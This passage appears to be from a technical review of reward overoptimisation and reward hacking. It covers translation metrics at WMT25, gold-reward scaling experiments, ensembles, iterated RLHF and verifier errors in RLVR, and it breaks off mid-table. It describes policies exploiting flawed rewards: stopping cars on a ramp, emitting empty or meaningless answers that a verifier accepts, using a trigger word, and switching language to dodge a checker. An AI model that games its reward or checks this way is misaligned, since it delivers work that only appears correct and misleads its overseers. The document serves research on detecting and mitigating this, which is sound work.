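A high score from a metric is no longer evidence of quality once that metric has been used to train a system or choose its translations. A common precaution is to evaluate the system with a different metric, and Kovacs and colleagues tested whether this works. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, used various metrics to choose among them, and had raters mark errors in the chosen translations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step.

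MetricX, a learned metric from Google, estimates errors, so lower scores are better. Choosing translations with MetricX lowered its score from 1.58 to 0.66. XCOMET, a later member of the COMET family, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1. Human raters found no general improvement over greedy decoding from MetricX or any other single learned metric, and they rated the chosen translations significantly worse in four combinations of metric and language pair. XCOMET's rise therefore overstated the quality of the chosen translations, while BLEU's steep fall understated it.

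Two learned metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, made the same mistake on a Chinese story in which a customer phones to ask whether an order has been shipped and the seller answers "not yet". Both picked a translation in which the seller has run out of stock. It reads well, but the raters counted it as a serious error of meaning. Choosing translations with one learned metric made them less accurate across most language pairs and generally more fluent for widely spoken languages. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that losing some accuracy to gain fluency was worthwhile in earlier studies, when translation models still wrote awkwardly, but not once the models became fluent.

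Combining metrics helped here too. The best method ranked the 128 samples by each metric and chose the sample with the best average rank. Overall, raters preferred the chosen translations to those from greedy decoding by a significant margin. The combination included both learned metrics and word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, so a fixed metric that is a poor target by itself can still be useful alongside learned ones. Only one person rated each translation, and the study did not have people evaluate translations chosen by BLEU alone.

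### Automatic and human rankings at WMT in 2025

The 2025 WMT competition compared metrics with human judgments on a larger scale, using systems that their developers had good reason to tune. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) ranked the systems twice. The automatic ranking usually combined three learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and a reference-free COMET) with two language models acting as judges. For the human ranking, annotators marked errors and, in most language pairs, scored each passage from 0 to 100.

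One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from a larger version of XCOMET and a language-model judge. The automatic ranking put it first in every language pair but one. Human raters placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs and usually placed Shy-hunyuan-MT lower.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT: automatic rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: automatic rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score |
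|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues think the training signal may explain the discrepancy, and note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to select translations. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the systems also differ in size, training data and the languages they handle well. Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion parameters, yet human raters still ranked it first among the smaller open systems in 10 language pairs, so the evidence doesn't show that training on learned metrics made it a bad translator. Its metric scores were too high, but nobody entered a copy trained without the metrics, so we don't know how much training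 on them improved it.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the separate scores behind the automatic ranking, which show where the exaggeration came from. For English-Czech, all three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini, while both language-model judges and the human raters put Gemini ahead, though one judge did so by only a tenth of a point. For Egyptian Arabic, the judges again put Gemini ahead, but they gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75 out of 100, while human raters gave it 3.2. Systems in this language pair tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety the task required.

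## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The WMT results suggest that some systems' metric scores were too high, but they can't show at what point in training quality stopped rising. To find that point, people would have to rate outputs from many stages of training for every reward model studied. Researchers usually avoid this work by using a large reward model in place of human raters. They treat its scores as the true reward and call them the gold reward.

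### A reward model in place of the labellers

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the researchers record the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these choices just as it would learn from people's.
4. The researchers optimise a policy against the proxy.
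5. The gold model scores the policy's outputs at each stage, but these scores play no part in training the policy.

In the founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They trained most of the proxies on 90,000 comparisons of answers to a broad range of instructions. They shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

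The method does not account for the gold model's own errors. People can prefer an answer that only looks right, as the grasping robot's judges did, and Gao and colleagues call the omission of such mistakes the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same bad outputs, the experiment will count those outputs as good.

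Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model that had learned from Reddit votes. In one of the settings they checked, 94% of a policy's stories had the same opening line at the point where the gold model rated the policy highest. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across the whole set. Experiments with a gold model therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the judge it learned from, which is only part of how far it departs from what people want.

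### How gold scores rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how much the proxy's errors reduce quality as the policy moves away from its starting point. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the position and height of the peak.

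| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | exp(α/β) |

With best-of-n, the gain disappears at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the divergence. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, or 7.4 times the divergence.

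With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, where it has gained 1.25 standard deviations. This is a divergence of 6.25, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. Halving β doubles the gain at the peak to 2.5 but moves the peak to a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach. With a proxy that good, best-of-n would not cause overoptimisation at any practical number of samples.

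Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It has an infinite slope at the origin, so it can't be right for very small distances, and they chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

If a proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising as long as the proxy score did, so its fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. They use noise to explain why, from the start, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score.

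### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so gold scores peaked later and higher. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the researchers could predict the peak from a proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so a larger proxy made little difference early in training and mainly delayed the decline.

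More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

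Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. The researchers had expected it to exploit the proxy sooner, but both policies reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. If this held generally, a developer could use a small policy to find a safe stopping point for a large one, which would take less compute.

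### The KL penalty as early stopping

The gold score in these experiments depended on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, not on the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but a policy trained without a penalty had about the same gold score when it reached that distance. Removing the penalty and stopping the run early could have produced an equally good model.

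The penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given distance, but not the gold score, so Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in their other experiments. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

Either safeguard requires the developer to know where to stop. Ordinary training has no gold score to show when quality peaks, so the developer needs fresh human ratings or a formula that predicts the peak.

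### How much improvement the data can support

Such a formula should depend on how many comparisons the proxy learned from, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for data. Aouad and colleagues derived one. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. If a policy may diverge from the starting model by at most K and can learn about quality only from M comparisons, then

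average gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit set by K follows from a standard inequality about relative entropy. The starting policy's choice of answers doesn't depend on their quality, so for any positive t, a policy at divergence K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M follows from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give the policy no information about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), and the 1 in the formula allows for prompts that have no relevant answer in the data. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy for which the gain is within a constant factor of the bound.

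Suppose a developer has 30,000 comparisons and collects 270,000 more. If data is the limit, the bound grows roughly as √log M. The logarithm rises from 10.3 to 12.6 and its square root from 3.21 to 3.55, so having ten times as many comparisons raises the bound by about 11%. The exact increase depends on p, and the full formula gives about 25% if only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a typical prompt. But if the developer keeps the policy within a divergence of 5, K is the limit with p close to 1, and the extra comparisons do not raise the bound.

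The formula also suggests letting the policy move to a divergence of about log(pM). Stopping well short of this wastes data, and going much further risks overoptimisation. For small K, the bound grows as the square root of the divergence, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The bound doesn't predict the later fall because it describes the best any policy could do with the data.

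In the accompanying experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of up to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they used best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these scores. For the smallest proxy, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation when f(M) was √log M, 99.0% when it was log M, 80.3% when it was √M and 57.1% when it was M.

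The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but for the smallest proxy it can't distinguish √log M from log M. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, tests favoured √log M. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so the results do not show the value of more comparisons per prompt. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights a fixed sample of answers to imitate training under a KL penalty, and did not train any policies.

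The theorem's weakest point is its assumption that qualities are independent, because what a reward model learns about one answer also affects how it scores similar ones. The fraction p represents this only crudely. A reward model that generalises well could exceed the bound, although the proxies in the experiment must have generalised somewhat and their gains still grew very slowly.

### Hand-written proxies and stronger policies

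A similar experiment can be run with fixed rules, and it needs no gold model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote both the true reward and the proxy for each task, so they knew the true reward exactly. They wrote nine flawed proxies for simulators of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some substituted a different measure for a goal, and some measured the right thing in only part of the environment.

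The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. More capable policies tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

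Besides model size, training time and the precision of the policy's actions affected the true reward. In Riverraid, more training on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In another traffic task, letting the policy control acceleration more precisely left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward.

Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even on the behaviour of the fully trained policies, which suggests that the proxies were not simply bad ones. The highway ramp was an exception, with a negative correlation. Not every flaw in a proxy made the true reward fall. For the epidemic, a proxy that gave too little weight to health caused no fall, but one that ignored the political cost of restrictions did.

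This appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the larger policy overoptimised no more than the smaller one, but several differences between the experiments could explain it. Gao and colleagues' two policies differed in size by a factor of five, a far narrower range than Pan and colleagues tried. They also compared policies at equal distances from the starting model, while Pan and colleagues compared them at the end of training, when a stronger policy may have moved further from its starting point. Finally, both of Gao and colleagues' policies could already write competently, whereas a small network in Pan and colleagues' experiments may have been unable to find the trick on the ramp at all.

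Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment suggests that policy size can matter for learned rewards as well. With one type of reward model, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were near their best gold scores when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. With another type of reward model, larger policies did better and did not decline early. A stopping point found on a small policy may therefore be wrong for a large one.

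The sudden falls are also a problem for early stopping, because a developer who extrapolates from smaller policies would see no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted one. They tested three such detectors on five tasks. Each failed on at least one task, with a less than 60% chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one.

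### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the labeller's preferred answer higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, they compared the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

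The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which is a little harsh for correlations of that size. The practical problem is that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Under heavy selection, the gold score hardly fell in some pairs but clearly fell in others of similar accuracy.

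The choice of comparisons in the accuracy test also affected how well it predicted the outcome. For PPO, the most useful test pairs compared a top answer with a middling one, because a policy in training soon stops producing poor answers. For best-of-n, pairs that compared a middling answer with a poor one worked better. Ranking five answers per prompt predicted the outcome somewhat better than comparing two.

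Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how fast a policy learns. If a reward model gives all of a policy's likely outputs nearly the same score, none of them stands out from the baseline and the policy barely changes, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

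(variance of the scores on the starting policy's outputs)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

The researchers tested this with a gold model, several proxies and a starting policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, all labelled by the gold model. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward by shrinking the gaps between gold scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that differences in variance do not come from the choice of units.

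| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy produced a higher gold score than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the improvement in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but these figures are based on only a handful of rewards.

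This result concerns speed, and accuracy still matters. In longer runs, the policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner, and their gold scores could fall. Razin and colleagues also note that a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice for best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. Among publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to raise the gold score as much.

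The table also shows why the choice of test answers can mislead. The proxy trained only on the public dataset looks far better than the one trained on the policy's answers when both are tested on that dataset, but worse when both are tested on the policy's answers. Proxies that were accurate only on the dataset tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on answers by the model being trained. Their reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, so perhaps none was especially weak on a particular model's answers.

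Raychev and colleagues compared reward models that read two stories and immediately name the better one with reward models that write out their reasoning first. The reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the models that answered immediately trained policies with higher peak gold ratings. The average difference was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two comparisons in three. Even within one training run, a reasoning model that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

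The gold model in that experiment also answered without reasoning first and belonged to the same family as the proxies, so it may have favoured policies trained by models like itself. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained with a non-reasoning reward model in 42 of them, which is close to even. The two kinds of reward model were also trained by different methods. The experiment adds to the evidence that accuracy is a poor way to choose a reward model for training, but it provides little evidence on whether reasoning is harmful.

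### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways to combine the scores. One is the mean. Another is the lowest score, so that an output must satisfy every model. The third is the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

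combined score = mean − λ · variance

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, and all give another answer 2.5. Averaging picks the first answer, whose mean is 3.0, because of a single model's error. Using the lowest score (1.9 for the first answer) or the penalised score (about 1.0 with λ = 0.5) picks the second answer.

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but in some experiments they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. Their ensembles had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, using the lowest score or the penalised score led to no overoptimisation, but using the mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with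 clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious methods reduced it but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The penalty was therefore more useful with an ensemble than alone.

These ensembles learned from a gold model's choices. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less encouraging conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models for each task. The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but two reward models built on different language models disagreed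 more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, and both worked better than a single reward model. But pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and even the separately pretrained ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. All the members of an ensemble had learned the same mistake from the data, so disagreement among them could not reveal it.

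A simple calculation shows the limit. Let each model's error be the sum of a shared part with variance s and an independent part with variance u. The error of the average of k models has variance

s + u/k

If s and u are both 0.5, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a related result: as the ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the models' average score, even if that average is biased.

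### Labelling the policy's new outputs

New labels can correct an error that every reward model shares, provided that the labeller doesn't share it too. In iterated RLHF, the developer trains a policy, collects comparisons of its latest outputs, trains a new reward model and repeats the process. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

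k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra βd log k grows slowly with k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to the total distance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds as the reward models agreed more closely with the gold model. The gains levelled off after three rounds for most variants, and all variants still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

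Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave much higher gold scores than training it on only the latest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample. They also found it safer to restart the policy from the original model in each round, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This is a reason to doubt Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round builds on the last.

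Relabelling probably would not have helped with the stories that shared an opening line, because the gold model would have kept rating them highly in every further round.

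## Rule-based checks, model judges and written rubrics in training language models

For some tasks, researchers can check outputs without human raters or a gold model. They can compare the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run a program against tests. Using the result of such a check directly as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier usually returns 1 if it accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it.

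Many developers combine these rewards with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If all 16 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

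### Rules for reasoning, learned rewards for the rest

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from a base model, without the usual imitation stage. The reward was the sum of the scores from two rules. One rule compared the final answer with the known solution or, for coding problems, ran the program on test cases. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. Neither rule evaluated the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

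DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had observed policies exploiting such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. The researchers didn't publish a controlled comparison of a reward model and rule-based checks on the same problems, so the decision rests on their experience.

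R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added examples to imitate and two reward models for general requests. One learned to score helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the order varied, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. To discourage a bias towards length, the researchers also kept the chosen and rejected answers about equally long overall. The other reward model learned to recognise unsafe answers from 106,000 prompts with labelled responses.

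DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It reported a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming problems fell.

This last stage mostly improved general answers, as judged by another language model. On two benchmarks that use such a judge, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (ArenaHard), while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Rules still scored the reasoning problems during this stage, so the learned rewards may not account for all of the improvement. The ArenaHard gain should be treated with particular caution, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format.

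DeepSeek used another rule to discourage the model from mixing languages, rewarding it for the share of its words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this rule kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the result easier to read. A fixed rule can therefore serve a human preference that is simple enough to measure by counting.

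### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain how the two combine when errors are random. If the verifier rejects a share b of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, then on average a right answer earns more than a wrong one by

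J = 1 − a − b

When b is 14% and a is 1%, J is 0.85, so the policy gets 85% of the signal a perfect verifier would give. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards, but a model from a different family collapsed when 30% were reversed.

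The two errors have different effects even when J is the same. Suppose only one of 16 answers to a hard question is right. If the verifier rejects it, all 16 score zero and the policy learns nothing from the correct answer. If all 16 are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer has an advantage of +3.9, and the update makes it more likely. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. With a correct verifier, it scored 20.8.

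Verifier errors do much more damage if the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. A fault that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because the policy never learned to exploit it. Policies can also learn to avoid wrong rejections. When a checker rejected answers in English, the policy began to answer in Chinese.

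The verifier's record can't show whether correct answers are becoming less common as the reward rises. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a verifier that accepts a share p of all answers, of which a share q are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). When p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the average reward rises by 10 percentage points, but correct answers fall from 45% to 42%. The problem can also reinforce itself, because accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

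Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect wrong answers that were accepted from the prompts, answers and verdicts alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Detecting the errors requires outside information, such as an audit that establishes whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the decline. A developer who reads some outputs and recognises nonsense also supplies outside information, so the proof does not rule out less formal monitoring.

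### Mathematical verifiers, before and during training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which answers matched the known solutions, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

Rules for comparing answers mostly erred by rejecting correct ones. When any of three widely used sets of rules accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers on average, and 78% on a particularly hard dataset. Such rules can fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, because only the stronger models could solve the complex problems on which the rules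 worked badly.

A language model can recognise that the two durations are equal, so Huang and colleagues used one to check the answers that the rules had rejected. A model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 49% of the correct answers among them, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning the model for verification raised these figures to 62% and 73% on this static test.

It performed worse in training. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with each verifier and recorded each copy's best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

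| Verifier used in training | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then the original 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned version | 55.6 |

After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, but GPT-4o's scores for the policy's answers did not improve. The policy had learned to produce nearly empty answers or long meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. Both GPT-4o's scores and the benchmark accuracy later collapsed. GPT-4o is also a model, and people had checked its scores only on ordinary answers, but the fall in benchmark accuracy confirms that those scores had correctly indicated a problem.

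Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers on 13 kinds of deliberately bad answers. Every verifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict accepted some of them, and one accepted 77.9% of answers of one kind. Larger models usually accepted fewer bad answers, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0% on average, ten times the rate of a general model of the same size.

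Verifiers that give a verdict without writing any reasoning accepted almost none of the misleading answers. The researchers suggest that a misleading answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, while a model trained only to separate right from wrong learns to ignore irrelevant text. When one of these direct verifiers was used as the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, with no collapse.

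The original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted more than 20% of the answers in several categories of deliberately bad answers, but the policy trained with it didn't exploit this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to find it. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same verifier, so one successful training run doesn't show that the verifier is safe.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

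Tests of computer programs tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because the tests may not cover the inputs on which a program fails. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found an incorrect solution that passed the tests.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a preregistered experiment to find out how such gaps affect training, with the main hypotheses and the margin for success fixed in advance. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, for which another project had generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward. Both versions used the same random seeds and compute, and each ran five times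 for 400 steps.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. On exercises held back from training and scored by the extra tests, the version trained on the extra tests led by only 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75, well within the preregistered margin of 1.5. The leaky original tests inflated the training reward but did not measurably harm the model.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests also stayed at about 15% throughout training, and untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model would have made anyway and did not teach it new ones. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, unlike the deliberate cheating on tests that can change a model's wider behaviour.

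The extra tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a mistaken test, an invalid input or a time limit. Counting every failure on the stricter suite as a wrong program would have overstated the problem by about a factor of two.

Developers can find many of these gaps before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and took those that passed the original tests. The share of these that failed the extra tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed them during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these failures.

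Two other models of about the same size gave broadly similar results, and extending the training to 800 steps didn't increase the number of rewarded errors. But all three models were small and the exercises were short, so the experiment can't show what a much stronger model would do with the same gaps over a long run.

### Seven faulty checks against an exact one

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. An access gate allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role, and the model has to say which features led to the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a given decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing the features that matter and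 no others.

The researchers then damaged this exact check in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version for 150 steps. The model's true score on unseen gates started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Check used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses a gate with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
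| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
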